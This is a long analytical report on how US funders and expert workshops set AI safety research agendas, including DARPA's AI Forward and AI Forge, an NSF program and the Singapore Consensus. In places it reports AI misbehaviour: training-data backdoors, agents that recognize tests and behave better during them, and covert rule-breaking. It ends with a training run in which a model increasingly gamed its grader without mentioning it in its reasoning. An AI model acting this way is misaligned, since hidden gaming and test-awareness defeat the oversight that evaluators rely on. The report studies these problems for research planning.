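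The fourth group, on attacks and defenses, produced the most specific entries. It pointed out that researchers had studied poisoned training data much less for robots and for AI agents that use other software than for chatbots. An attacker might plant examples that teach a robot to do something harmful when it receives a secret signal. The group proposed building standard test environments for such attacks, an idea a funder could easily turn into a solicitation. It also listed attacks on groups of cooperating AI agents, the security of models that reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1, and the use of interpretability as a defense. Any of this work would have been ineligible in 2023 if its main purpose was to secure a system against attackers.

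The rest of the agenda is less useful to a program manager. Alur and colleagues wrote that safety should be "a first-class design objective," which almost any applicant could claim to support. They also argued that government should pay for the research because safety is hard to sell and companies give it a lower priority. Companies may give safety in general a lower priority, but they have their own reasons to stop strangers from taking over their AI agents. For each problem, a funder would need to ask whether companies would do the research without government money, and to ask other people as well as the university researchers who stand to gain from the answer.

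Alur and colleagues, who organized the workshop, also described the program more narrowly than NSF had. In 2023 NSF invited work on medicine, finance and general models. Two years later, Alur and colleagues wrote that the program had selected research on "autonomous systems that incorporate learning algorithms."

### How guest lists carry over

The Pennsylvania workshop shows the simplest way for one program's choices to affect the next. NSF pays a group of researchers, requires them to meet, and asks the attendees what it should fund. The organizers can add guests, as they did here, but the grantees are included by default.

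Several people also connect this workshop with earlier ones. Johnson worked on DARPA's Assured Autonomy program at Vanderbilt, helped run the verification competition, co-chaired SafeTAI and attended the 2025 workshop. Galois had been a DARPA contractor. Fisher spoke in Pittsburgh in 2016 and at SafeTAI in 2022, then oversaw AI Forward in 2023. Prabhakar was one of NSF's program managers for the 2025 meeting.

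By contrast, none of the four people who gave overview talks at Berkeley took part in 2025. At least one former CHAI student, Andrea Bajcsy, attended as a professor at Carnegie Mellon. The Berkeley group had lost its bid for a program, so it had no grantees for NSF to call together.

People who are invited again know which ideas have failed, and they can speak frankly with officials they have met before. But agreement between workshops is weaker evidence when the same people attend, as with the Pentagon's recurring lists.

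### A study with the same sponsor

Open Philanthropy also paid for the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a consensus study that sets out a research agenda. Its committee looked for cultural and technical gaps between how people develop machine learning and how safety engineers work. The 2016 White House workshop had ended with a similar wish to bring the two fields together. Tom Dietterich, who spoke at that workshop, was on the study's committee.

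The National Academies committee had a narrower scope than the Pennsylvania workshop. It focused mainly on cyber-physical systems, and considered how to define and measure their safety and how to judge whether a machine with learned components is robust. It left out security against attackers, which had its own working group in Pennsylvania. It also set aside the role of the people who use, operate and develop the machines, which it said deserved deeper treatment. The Pennsylvania workshop included safety for people in its definition.

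For a program manager, the committee's agenda has the authority of a reviewed consensus. The workshop's agenda covers chatbots, AI agents and attacks, where many of the newer risks are, but it only summarizes what four groups discussed in an afternoon.

The two agendas are also less independent than they look. George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania chaired the National Academies committee, attended the workshop, and shared one of the program's first-round awards with a colleague, Nikolai Matni (Mallon, 2023, *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*). This is not improper, since a leading expert on the safety of learning-enabled machines is an obvious choice for all three roles. But where the study and the workshop recommend the same research, a funder should not count them as separate opinions.

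NSF offered grants through its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program only in fiscal years 2023 and 2024, and has since archived the program. By 2025, the grantees it had brought together had drawn up a new agenda, but the program was no longer taking proposals.

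## How a long list of ideas is cut to a short one

Experts who spend two days naming problems usually name more than a funder can pay for. Each of the four working groups at the University of Pennsylvania drew up its own entries, and a funding agency would still have had to choose among them. The rule for choosing matters because two rules can lead to different choices even when the experts' opinions are the same.

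Suppose five experts rate three problems from 1 to 5, with 5 the most important.

| Problem | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Eva | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots that flatter users | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.8 |
| AI agents that delete files by mistake | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.4 |
| Models that do badly on safety tests on purpose | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2.6 |

If each expert votes for a favorite, flattery wins with three of the five votes. If the organizers average the ratings, the problem of agents deleting files wins, because nobody rated it below 3. If they pick the problem with the highest single rating, the problem of models cheating on safety tests wins, because Eva gave it a 5.

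Voting ignores how poorly some participants rate the winner. Averaging the ratings favors ideas that everyone finds fairly important. Ranking ideas by their highest single rating keeps an idea that only one participant understands, but it also keeps an idea that one participant has mistakenly overrated.

### AI Forward and the ideas that drew a crowd

DARPA's AI Forward workshops in the summer of 2023 came closest to choosing by vote. The agency had narrowed the subject beforehand. In DefenseScoop's *How DARPA’s AI Forward program seeks ‘new directions’*, Turek named three areas that DARPA considered essential to trustworthy AI: the theory of what AI can do, ways to engineer it predictably, and teamwork between people and machines.

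About 200 people took part, half of them online in June and half in Boston from late July. Applicants described their expertise and the ideas they thought most important, and the government selection panel looked for people who could produce new ideas. Fisher told DARPA Public Affairs that the agency turned away anyone who only wanted to watch, because observers might lead participants to disengage.

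The participants began by finishing the sentence "Wouldn't it be great if" on sticky notes, which they put on a wall and sorted by similarity. Small groups then chose ideas and discussed what would make them possible or impossible, while assigned critics looked for weaknesses. The groups kept returning to the ideas that attracted "critical mass and passion." At the end of each workshop, the groups wrote three-page papers and recorded ten-minute videos.

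This process cut roughly 800 ideas to 35, about 4 percent of the total. Fisher acknowledged that many of the 800 overlapped, so the cut was less severe than it looks. If each idea appeared on four notes, for example, there were 200 different ideas and the participants kept 17.5 percent of them.

Picking the ideas that attract the most enthusiasm has a practical advantage for a funder, since the people who gather around an idea may later bid to work on it. But Eva's problem would probably not have been picked this way, and enthusiasm is a poor measure of how serious a problem is or whether someone else is already funding it.

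The most popular technical themes were human-AI alignment, ways to describe social norms and human values, and defenses against people who use those values as a weapon. Detecting and preventing AI-enabled attacks was also popular. DARPA then chose three short research efforts: Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions (FACT), Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams (EMHAT) and Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery (FoundSci). According to DARPA's descriptions of them, the workshops informed all three.

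| Effort | What DARPA wanted | Closest idea that Fisher reported | How close |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACT | A chatbot that slows people down by questioning their assumptions and its own | Adding friction so that people think carefully about what an AI tells them | Very close, including the word "friction" |
| EMHAT | Simulated people and AI agents, to study how such teams perform | Better ways to evaluate AI and decide when to trust it | Partial |
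| FoundSci | An "autonomous scientist" that proposes and refines hypotheses | Advancing the pace of science | Loose, since the idea is hardly more than a goal |

The 800 ideas were cut to 35 by popularity, but officials chose the final three projects, and they didn't simply take the most popular themes. FACT is the best evidence that the workshops changed what a project was about. EMHAT could have come from DARPA's earlier interest in human-machine teamwork, and many people outside the workshops wanted faster science. None of the three was mainly about AI-enabled attacks or the misuse of values, though DARPA could have covered those in other programs. FACT touches on alignment, because its software is supposed to work out what a person intends.

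The choices also differ in how neglected they were. DARPA argued that companies have little reason to build a chatbot that interrupts, because they profit from making chatbots pleasant to use. That is a good case for public money. An AI scientist was a less neglected choice, because many companies would like to sell one.

### What the three efforts produced

The efforts were small and fast. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* describes contracts that start within three months of a call and take up to 18 months to test whether an idea is feasible. Defense One's *DARPA seeks AI-powered ‘autonomous scientist’ to help researchers* (2023) reported that FoundSci offered up to $1 million. The call for EMHAT followed in January 2024, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Industry asked for modeling and simulation to evaluate artificial intelligence*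 (2024).

FACT has the clearest published result. Nath, Graff and colleagues (2025), in *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework*, trained a language model to step in when people working together hold contradictory beliefs. In one task, three people work out the weights of colored blocks. If one is sure the red block is heaviest and another has seen evidence that it isn't, the model should get the group to look again without giving away the answer.

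People rarely do this for each other. The groups weighing blocks did it about four times per conversation, so the researchers had very few examples to train on. To get more, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o write and score possible interventions, which produced about 125,000 training pairs, each with a better and a worse intervention. Human judges compared a sample of 100 pairs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement among the judges was 0.92 for a card puzzle and 0.58 for the blocks.

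The trained model produced better interventions on three benchmarks than models trained with rival methods. Because GPT-4o wrote so much of the material, this is better evidence for the training method than for the claim that a commander would make better decisions. *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry* (2026), a follow-up, reports that the method improved reasoning on tasks where everyone could see the same things. It tries to extend the method to cases where people see different things, as a pilot and a soldier on the ground usually do.

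FACT also led to another workshop, on how much people should rely on language models. DARPA's *Conference on Language Modeling Workshop* (2025) announced that project researchers from six universities would hold it in Montreal that October.

There is less to report from the other two. *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* (Nguyen, 2024) describes preliminary simulations that compared how well different language models imitate the way people come to trust an AI teammate. The method could save a great deal of money if the simulated people behave like real ones, but researchers need to test real people to check that. DARPA lists FoundSci as complete but gives no results in its public description.

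### The Singapore Consensus and the limits of agreement

The participants who met in Singapore on April 26, 2025, started with a draft, unlike most of those in AI Forward. The resulting paper, *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), lists research priorities for the safety of general-purpose AI. The draft came from a committee of eight, including Yoshua Bengio of the Mila institute in Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Lan Xue of Tsinghua University in Beijing. They combined the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by 33 governments, with 13 other sources, including agendas from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

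The committee sent the draft to all the participants, more than 100 people from 11 countries. They came from American and Chinese universities, government safety institutes, nonprofits and most of the leading American AI companies. One was Richard Mallah, whose warnings about misaligned AI drew no questions at the White House workshop in 2016. The writers then revised the draft several times in response to written comments and discussion at the meeting, keeping points on which they found broad agreement.

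The document has three parts:

- Risk assessment covers ways to measure how likely and how severe a harm is, such as experiments on whether a chatbot makes people better at planning a biological attack.
- Development covers how to specify what a system should do, build it and check the result.
- Control covers what happens after release, including monitoring, off-switches and methods for supervising AI that may resist supervision.

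Only some entries are specific enough to fund, such as one to calculate how reliably weaker AI systems can oversee stronger ones when people stack several layers of oversight. The entry on filtering training data is too vague. It lists the difficulties and ends with the statement that "frontiers for future work include addressing these challenges."

The larger problem for a funder is that the list isn't ranked. The writers reported that experts disagree widely about loss of control, meaning AI that operates outside human control with no clear way to regain it. Some consider it implausible within the next several years, and others consider it likely. Both camps can support research on measuring the risk, so the topic made the list. But the list doesn't help an official with $10 million decide whether to spend $1 million or $9 million of it on loss of control. The document recommends learning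 from voting and other accepted procedures when people disagree about how AI should behave, but its writers don't describe voting on their own priorities.

Requiring agreement also works against unusual ideas. Under a strict version of the rule, any one of 100 participants could remove an entry by objecting. A familiar topic that each person has a 0.1 percent chance of opposing would survive with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. An unfamiliar topic that each person has a 2 percent chance of opposing would survive with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent, even though 98 people out of 100 would typically accept it. The Singapore process was surely more flexible, but any process based on broad agreement also favors familiar topics.

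It also gives little indication of which research is neglected, because a list compiled partly from the agendas of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind will include much of what those companies already work on. The writers left out AI policy research, though they acknowledged that technical solutions alone would not make AI safe.

Consensus is more useful for getting rivals to cooperate. The document gives the example of Boeing and Airbus, which share safety information although they compete for customers, and it identifies AI research that companies or countries could share in the same way. For that purpose, having both Chinese and American laboratories sign is more useful than a ranking. DARPA also wanted agreement from its January 2026 workshop with AI companies. *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026) calls the result a "consensus-driven technical roadmap."

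A second Singapore meeting, in May 2026, brought together more than 100 people from 13 countries and led to an updated list.

| Topic | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing society for AI failures and misuse | Subsection of control | Fourth part of the document |
| Tracking AI models and agents in wider use | Subsection of control | Moved to the fourth part |
| AI agents | Part of the general discussion | Also has a companion report with ten principles for managing their risks |
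| Models that anyone can download | Discussed under robustness | Separate section |
| Models that recognize when someone is testing them | No separate entry | Named as a threat to the validity of tests |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Separate section | Part of a larger section on evaluation |
| The science of measuring AI risk | Separate section | No separate section |

Most of these changes respond to events, such as growing misuse and some models beginning to detect that they were being tested. Updating the list after a year was sensible, and much quicker than the decade between the Pentagon's 2015 strategy and its guidebook. But the new version adds far more than it removes. This naturally happens when people draft by agreement, because adding an entry pleases someone and removing one may offend whoever proposed it.

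### Scoring projects one at a time

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop run by RAND, a research organization, and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems for developers and governments. The researchers interviewed five experts and compiled a list of 60 possible projects. They then invited 14 people to the workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. The participants proposed more projects, and after the researchers merged duplicates, 68 remained. Each participant rated the projects from 1 to 5 for importance before discussing them in small groups.

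The organizers then converted the ratings to points, counting a 5 as 100, a 4 as 10, a 3 as 1, a 2 as 0 and a 1 as −10, to match how they had described the scores to participants. The table shows the four projects with the highest average importance and two that did well on cost-effectiveness. Spread is the standard deviation of the original ratings, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 2 when half the raters choose 1 and half choose 5.

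| Project | Importance | Spread | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 1.12 | 0.18 |
| Sharing government intelligence with AI companies | 46.75 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Rules for what AI agents may access | 46.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Hardware that protects models while they run | 42.73 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Specifications for expert attacks that test AI security | 18.00 | 1.22 | 1.27 |
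| Online collection of AI security guidance | 8.75 | 1.06 | 2.29 |

The online collection has the lowest importance score of the 20 projects whose scores Gekker and colleagues published. They did not publish scores for the other 48, so outsiders can't see which projects came last. This is a loss for funders, who can learn as much from what experts rejected as from what they chose. Across all 68 projects, the spread in each project's ratings ranged from 0.50 to 1.34 and averaged 0.89, so a rating typically differed from the project's average by about a point.

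Which project won depended on the stretched scale. For each of the four leading projects, only one set of whole-number ratings matches the published average and spread.

| Project | Ratings that fit | Ordinary average | Stretched average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence strategy | Four 5s, two 4s, two 3s, one 2 | 4.00 | 46.89 |
| Sharing intelligence | Five 5s, six 4s, one 3 | 4.33 | 46.75 |
| Rules for AI agents | Five 5s, five 4s, two 3s | 4.25 | 46.00 |
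| Protective hardware | Four 5s, seven 4s | 4.36 | 42.73 |

If the ratings are averaged in the ordinary way, the deterrence strategy falls from first of the four projects to last, and the protective hardware rises from last to first. The organizers allowed participants to skip projects, and only nine of the 14 appear to have rated the deterrence strategy. One more rating could easily have changed the order, so it seems fair to treat the four projects as tied.

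The stretched scale behaves much like the rule of taking the highest single rating. In the example with Eva, it gives flattery 2 points, the file-deleting agents 4.6 and the models that cheat on safety tests 20. The scale is reasonable if a 5 means ten times as important as a 4, which is how the organizers interpreted their own guide, but less so if some participants used a 5 to mean "slightly better than a 4," as people often do on forms.

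Cost-effectiveness came from a formula:

cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and two researchers searched public sources for groups already working on it. A project with an importance of 40 and an effort of 4 scores 40 ÷ (4 × 1) = 10 if nobody is working on it, and 40 ÷ (4 × 5) = 2 if four groups are. Of the three procedures, only this one includes a measure of how neglected a project is. The measure is crude, since a small nonprofit counts as much as a large company and secret work doesn't count at all.

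The formula also favors easy projects. The online collection came first although its importance was less than a fifth of the deterrence strategy's. The protective hardware had the lowest cost-effectiveness of the published 20, even though all 11 people who rated it apparently gave it a 4 or a 5. Gekker and colleagues helpfully published both rankings, which an agency that exists to take on hard problems would want to see.

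They also disclosed that Irregular could profit from several of the recommendations. The company sells security tests and audits, and the final list includes test specifications and audit protocols. RAND gave its outside reviewers the disclosure and asked them to check whether the method favored the company. Of the 20 published projects, the test specifications had the widest disagreement, so it would be wise for a funder to get more opinions before funding those specifications.

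The easiest part of this procedure for other workshops to copy is rating ideas before discussing them. Suppose each expert, judging alone, has a 60 percent chance of picking the better of two projects. A majority of 15 experts who judge independently will pick it about 79 percent of the time. If the other 14 follow the first person to speak, the chance is only 60 percent. At AI Forward, participants could see which ideas were drawing a crowd, so ideas that were popular early could attract still more people. Before the workshops, DARPA had applicants write down which ideas they thought were most important, but the only use Fisher described for the answers was choosing participants.

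Discussion is still useful after the ratings are in, because it can bring out facts that most participants don't know. One participant seems to have given the deterrence strategy a 2 while four others gave it a 5. The organizers could have asked that person to explain the objection and then had everyone rate the project again in private.

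## AI Forge, the 2026 agenda written with AI companies

Participants in DARPA's AI Forge workshop in January 2026 had to work within three topics that the White House had chosen, whereas AI Forward's participants could propose almost any idea. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for a DARPA-led program "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness." DARPA would work with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that works on testing AI. DARPA's *AI Forge*, published in June 2026, lists the 15 problems that came out of the workshop.

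Interpretability here means explaining a model's behavior well enough for its operators to act on the explanation. Adversarial robustness means a system keeps working as intended under attack. DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent." Safety researchers mostly use the term more narrowly, for safeguards that hold even if a model is working against its operators. DARPA's definition also covers much of what those researchers would call alignment.

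The workshop can't take credit for the three topics. It could only influence which problems DARPA chose within them.

### Who was in the room

Attendees included eight frontier AI companies, chief AI officers from more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies, and other officials. DARPA's accounts do not name the companies. They don't mention any universities, so academia probably wasn't represented, although some of the other officials may have been professors on leave, whom NSF often employs.

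It is also unclear how much of the list came from the workshop. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information addressed to universities, credits the workshop with defining the challenges. In the agenda itself, DARPA says it drew on the workshop, the Action Plan, conversations with the plan's authors, and guidance from the three agencies. Without minutes or an early draft, outsiders can't tell which entries a company proposed.

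On June 1, DARPA published the finished list and gave universities, which were to do the research, three weeks to describe their capabilities. Each could send one response, authorized by a senior administrator. The University of Colorado's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* collected details from its researchers, who could not reply individually. DARPA asked universities about their facilities, past research and ability to sign a subcontract within 30 days. It also asked them to rank the three topics by interest, but not to say which problems the list had missed.

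Nearly 130 responses came in, which DARPA said "validates the urgent, nationwide demand" for the program. The responses show that enough researchers were available. But universities were hoping for grants, and would probably have answered in similar numbers if the list had named fifteen other AI problems.

For the earlier National Robotics Initiative, NSF drew on a roadmap written by researchers. In 2026 Erwin Gianchandani, head of NSF's technology directorate, welcomed a program that instead gave researchers a roadmap written by others.

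### The fifteen challenges

| Topic | Challenge | What the research should make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Causes inside a model | Show which internal mechanisms produce a decision, and predict failures from them |
| Interpretability | Failures after many steps | Find the root cause of a late failure without seeing the model's internals |
| Interpretability | Automatic explanations | Produce accurate explanations for different users and kinds of data |
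| Interpretability | Explaining agents | Trace an AI agent's goals, plans, memory and use of other software |
| Interpretability | Judging AI scientists | Check scientific results that are beyond human experts |
| Control | Steerable models | Get a model to recognize its own uncertainty and ask for help |
| Control | Provenance | Record where each part of an AI system came from and what has changed |
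| Control | Limits on agents | Keep an agent within its permissions |
| Control | Correction during use | Bring an agent back when it departs from its instructions |
| Control | Predictive evaluation | Forecast from tests how an agent will behave in use |
| Robustness | Corrupted training data | Limit the harm from data that someone has tampered with |
| Robustness | Adapting attackers | Defend against opponents who learn from each attempt |
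| Robustness | Groups of agents | Keep a group working after an attacker has taken over some members |
| Robustness | Learning during use | Let a system keep learning without letting an attacker mislead it |
| Robustness | Measuring robustness | Give certifying officials measurements they can rely on |

Each entry has a "driving question" and about a page of explanation, which makes the list more useful to an official than the Pentagon's 2015 challenges. Some entries are still very broad, such as the one on AI scientists, which covers chemistry, biology, materials, space and AI itself.

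This defense agenda also includes several ideas from alignment research. DARPA asks for work on goals that fail to capture what people intended, models that learn a different goal from the one their developers meant, and deception. It also mentions scalable oversight, which Amodei and colleagues named in 2016 but the safety section of that year's federal plan left out.

### Predicting a failure from its internal cause

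DARPA's first challenge is based on the complaint that many interpretability methods find only correlations. Suppose a model sorts field reports into urgent and routine, and researchers notice a pattern of activity inside it that appears when it processes 90 of the 100 reports it marks urgent. The pattern might be causing those decisions or just accompanying them.

To find out, the researchers suppress the pattern and run the same 100 reports again. If the model still marks 97 of them urgent, the pattern probably had little effect. If it marks only 20, the pattern was causing most of the decisions. They then discover that capital letters set the pattern off. This lets them predict that the model will mark routine reports urgent if someone types them in capitals, a failure nobody has seen yet. They can write 50 such reports to test the prediction.

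Causes are harder to identify in real models, because a second mechanism may take over when researchers suppress the first, making a genuine cause look harmless. DARPA also wants to know how mechanisms behave under stress and how they shift during operation, because a cause identified in the laboratory may not be the one at work in the field. Still, the challenge suggests a clear way to measure success, by counting how many predicted failures happen and how many failures happen that researchers did not predict.

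### Tests that predict behavior in use

An agency can learn little from ordinary benchmarks about how an agent will behave on the job, and a capable agent may learn to recognize them. If an agent wrongly deletes records in 2 percent of real tasks but never does so when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes nine tests out of ten, testers will see the failure in only 0.2 percent of their tests, a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests would make that estimate more precise without correcting the error. The Pentagon's earlier testers had a billion cases to consider, but didn't have to worry that a drone would recognize the test range and fly better there.

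Rare failures are hard to measure even when the agent does not detect that it is being tested. To be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, testers need about 30,000 tasks without a single failure, because 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Those tasks also have to resemble the real ones.

DARPA therefore wants testers to interfere with an agent's surroundings as well as watch the agent. They could run the same task twice, cut off its access to a database halfway through the second run, and compare what the agent does. DARPA also asks for benchmarks that keep changing, searches for deception, and ways to estimate the risk of rare catastrophes. Checking whether these methods predict behavior requires records of what agents did in real use, and companies and agencies have far more of those records than universities do.

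### Training on data that nobody can check

Developers train large models on text from across the internet, and DARPA thinks it is probably impossible to guarantee that all of this text is genuine. An attacker who plants a few documents in it may give a model a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in particular circumstances. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents were enough to create a simple backdoor in models of several sizes. In a collection of a billion documents, that would be one in every four million.

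DARPA asks researchers to assume that some bad data will get through and to limit what it can do. One known method splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and lets the models vote. Suppose there are 101 models, and 80 of them label a file dangerous while 21 label it safe. Each planted document is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. With 29 planted documents, the vote is at worst 51 to 50 and the label is still "dangerous", but 30 could flip it. The developer therefore knows that up to 29 planted documents can't change this label, without having to find any of them.

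But each model learns from only about 1 percent of the data. This may be acceptable for a program that labels files, but it would ruin a large chatbot, and voting on free-form answers is difficult anyway. DARPA is also interested in training methods that resist tampering, and in tests that detect a backdoor's effects when nobody can find the documents that caused it.

### How the list changed

DARPA promised to revise the list every six months. By October 2026, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, on the program's contractor-run website, listed nine challenges in four areas. The matches below are approximate because they are based on the titles and each area's guiding question.

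| Second-cycle challenge | June challenges it seems to include | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Predict emerging failure | Causes inside a model | Narrowed |
| Establish causal accountability | Causes inside a model; failures after many steps; explaining agents | Merged |
| Enforce authorized bounds | Limits on agents; correction during use | Merged |
| Verify steerability as objectives and conditions change | Steerable models | Kept |
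| Control autonomous R&D and experimentation | A small part of limits on agents | Added |
| Preserve mission integrity against adaptive adversaries | Adapting attackers; groups of agents | Merged |
| Sustain secure and available AI through compromise and disruption | Corrupted training data; learning during use; groups of agents | Merged, with more on recovery |
| Verify scientific outputs of AI systems that exceed human expertise | Judging AI scientists | Moved to assurance |
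| Maintain defensible mission assurance over time | Predictive evaluation; provenance; measuring robustness | Merged and moved to assurance |

Automatic explanations have no obvious successor. The fourth area, AI assurance, was not among the Action Plan's topics, so DARPA evidently had some freedom to go beyond what the White House had set. Nine challenges are also easier to cover with a handful of projects, but the merged titles are vaguer. For example, a researcher could tell what "resilience to training data compromise" meant, but sustaining AI through "disruption" might include keeping it running through a power cut.

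The main addition is the control of AI systems that do research themselves. In June this was only an example within another entry, about limiting the damage if an AI scientist misbehaves. Experts had already discussed the issue at a workshop on automating AI research that CSET held in July 2025. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports that some observers expected full automation to speed up AI progress and make the technology harder to understand and control, while others saw it as an extension of ordinary software tools. In slides from 2026, Marge, who manages AI Forge, credited two models released that February with "recursive self-improvement," or AI helping to build better AI. CAISI's name had also changed, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, although Horvitz's mention of superintelligence in Pittsburgh ten years earlier had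 caused some amusement.

Revising the list quickly let DARPA promote this problem within months, whereas the Pentagon's testers had taken a decade to give training data its own entry. But no project from the first cycle could have finished before the second list appeared, so the changes can't reflect what researchers learned by working on the problems. The list will typically change twice during a project that takes a full year.

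### One-year projects and no announced awards

DARPA told universities to expect several awards a year, for projects lasting up to a year and costing $750,000 to $3 million or more. But in the first cycle, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a project could cost at most $1.5 million, including labor and overhead. Computing and access to frontier models were budgeted separately.

Riverside Research, which administers the competition, collects five-page abstracts and passes them to a Governing Council. The council invites some teams to a Pitch Day and then picks the winners. Each university may submit one abstract per cycle, and it must address one challenge. Funding therefore depends on the list more than in any of the earlier cases, because a good proposal on an unlisted problem is ineligible. The one-challenge rule also means that most challenges may go unfunded in a given cycle.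 If the council chose six projects, at least nine of the original fifteen challenges would get nothing.

A year is long enough to build a test or adapt a known defense, but very short for developing what DARPA calls "a broadly applicable causal science of model behavior," especially since the lead researcher may spend as little as a fifth of their time on the project.

In late August the program's website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. GovSignals' *AI Forge* describes the first cycle as closed, but by early December 2026 DARPA had not publicly announced any awards. The workshop has therefore helped decide what universities can apply for, but it is too early to say whether it has changed which research gets funded.

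### Whether companies neglect these problems

DARPA argued that the challenges are "underfunded and under-explored" because they "lack immediate commercial payoff." For the three topics as a whole, this claim is hard to reconcile with what companies had published before the workshop.

In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how one of the company's models named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. DARPA requests this kind of causal experiment in its first challenge. The same year, OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research studied covert rule-breaking by models and found that the models behaved better when they recognized that they were being tested. Google researchers published a design to protect AI agents from malicious instructions in the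 material they read. Anthropic also contributed to the result about 250 documents.

Companies have commercial reasons for this work. A bank won't buy an agent that can move money unless it has some confidence that the agent will stay within its permissions.

The premise is more convincing for narrower problems. Few commercial customers need an agent that can handle documents at several levels of classification without leaking anything between them, or a group of agents that keeps working after an enemy has captured some of them. DARPA mentions both, but most of its 15 entries are about AI in general, so a project could satisfy them by doing work a company would have paid for anyway.

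Public money could still be useful where companies are active. A standard test benefits every developer, including those that didn't pay for it, so each company has a reason to let someone else build it. The number of company papers also doesn't prove that the total effort matches the size of the problem. In DARPA's June announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), Marge argued instead that companies have the scale and universities have the deep research, and that work needing both is difficult for either alone. This is a better case for the program than the claim that companies neglect the subject, because it applies even if they are working on it.

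### What companies bring and what they gain

AI companies see failures first because they work with new models before anyone else can use them. They can also examine the models' internal activity and usage records, which outsiders never get. A professor who studies a small public model may spend a year on a weakness that larger models no longer have. A company training language models might have warned Joshua Elliott's DARPA program that these models would soon overtake the program's methods. Participants in the assured autonomy and University of Pennsylvania workshops mostly lacked this knowledge, since almost nobody from a frontier company attended.

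Companies also decide whether anyone uses the results. A university can invent a training method that resists tampering, but only the developer can apply it to a frontier model. *Launching University RFI and Critical AI Challenges Report*, a post on the forum LessWrong that shared Marge's letter to researchers, supported AI Forge on the grounds that bringing government, academia and industry together was crucial to getting alignment research into government and military systems.

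One argument against company participation is that any company hoping to sell AI to the military gains if taxpayers fund the research that makes its product acceptable. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that in July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to help it develop uses of AI for national security missions. DARPA has not said whether those four were at the workshop.

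DARPA openly advertised these benefits, telling companies that taking part would "expand national security credibility" and help them "shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI. The second benefit is more troubling, because a supplier would be helping to design the checks its own products must pass. DARPA also warned universities that company representatives might read their responses to the June request. Projects should release their results under permissive open-source licenses, so companies can use them for free, but so can their smaller rivals and independent safety researchers.

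A less visible risk is that the participants leave out questions none of them wants to ask. None of the 15 challenges is about which missions are unsuitable for AI. In the entry on systems that learn during use, DARPA "takes the position that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks" and asks only how to secure such systems. There is no evidence that a company wrote that sentence, and military officials have their own reasons to want machines that adapt quickly. But a few independent researchers among the participants might have insisted on treating whether the benefits outweigh the risks as an open question.

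Leaving universities out kept professors from writing an agenda around their own grants, but it replaced them with companies that could have a similar conflict of interest as possible suppliers. The companies' knowledge is a good reason to ask them in detail what fails and what they are already working on, but a much weaker reason to make the list depend on their agreement.

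## Which of the named problems had turned up by late 2026

AI Forge is too recent to judge by its results, but the lists of 2016, 2020 and 2023 are old enough to compare with what went wrong afterward. This comparison uses two measures from the study of search engines. Precision is the share of listed problems that turned up, and recall is the share of the problems that turned up that had been listed.

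Suppose a hospital is about to buy a robot that delivers medicine, and its nurses name ten things that might go wrong. Five years later, the incident log contains twelve kinds of problem. Six of them, such as the robot blocking a fire door, were on the nurses' list. The nurses hadn't named the rest, such as visitors using the robot as a table. The list's precision is 0.6, because six of the ten problems on it occurred, and its recall is 0.5, because the nurses had named six of the twelve that occurred.

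Precision and recall are each easy to raise alone. If the nurses had named only flat batteries, and the batteries did go flat, their precision would be 1.0 but their recall would be 1/12, or about 0.08. If they had written only "the robot does not work as intended," both scores would be 1.0, but the hospital would have learned nothing it could act on. A fair score therefore has to treat vague entries separately.

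### Thirteen kinds of failure

The reference list below has thirteen kinds of failure, all of which became public after the AI Forward workshops of summer 2023, the most recent of the meetings to be scored. Eleven happened in systems in use or in a developer's own training or testing, and the other two rest on contested accounts.

Developers often train a model by having a program grade its work, and the model may learn to get a good grade without doing the task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which this got worse. A penalty for such shortcuts had accidentally applied to the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google avoids penalizing that reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the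 figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Signs of gaming in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, while mentions of it in the reasoning fell by 61 percent. The share of cases in which the model gamed the grader without mentioning it rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

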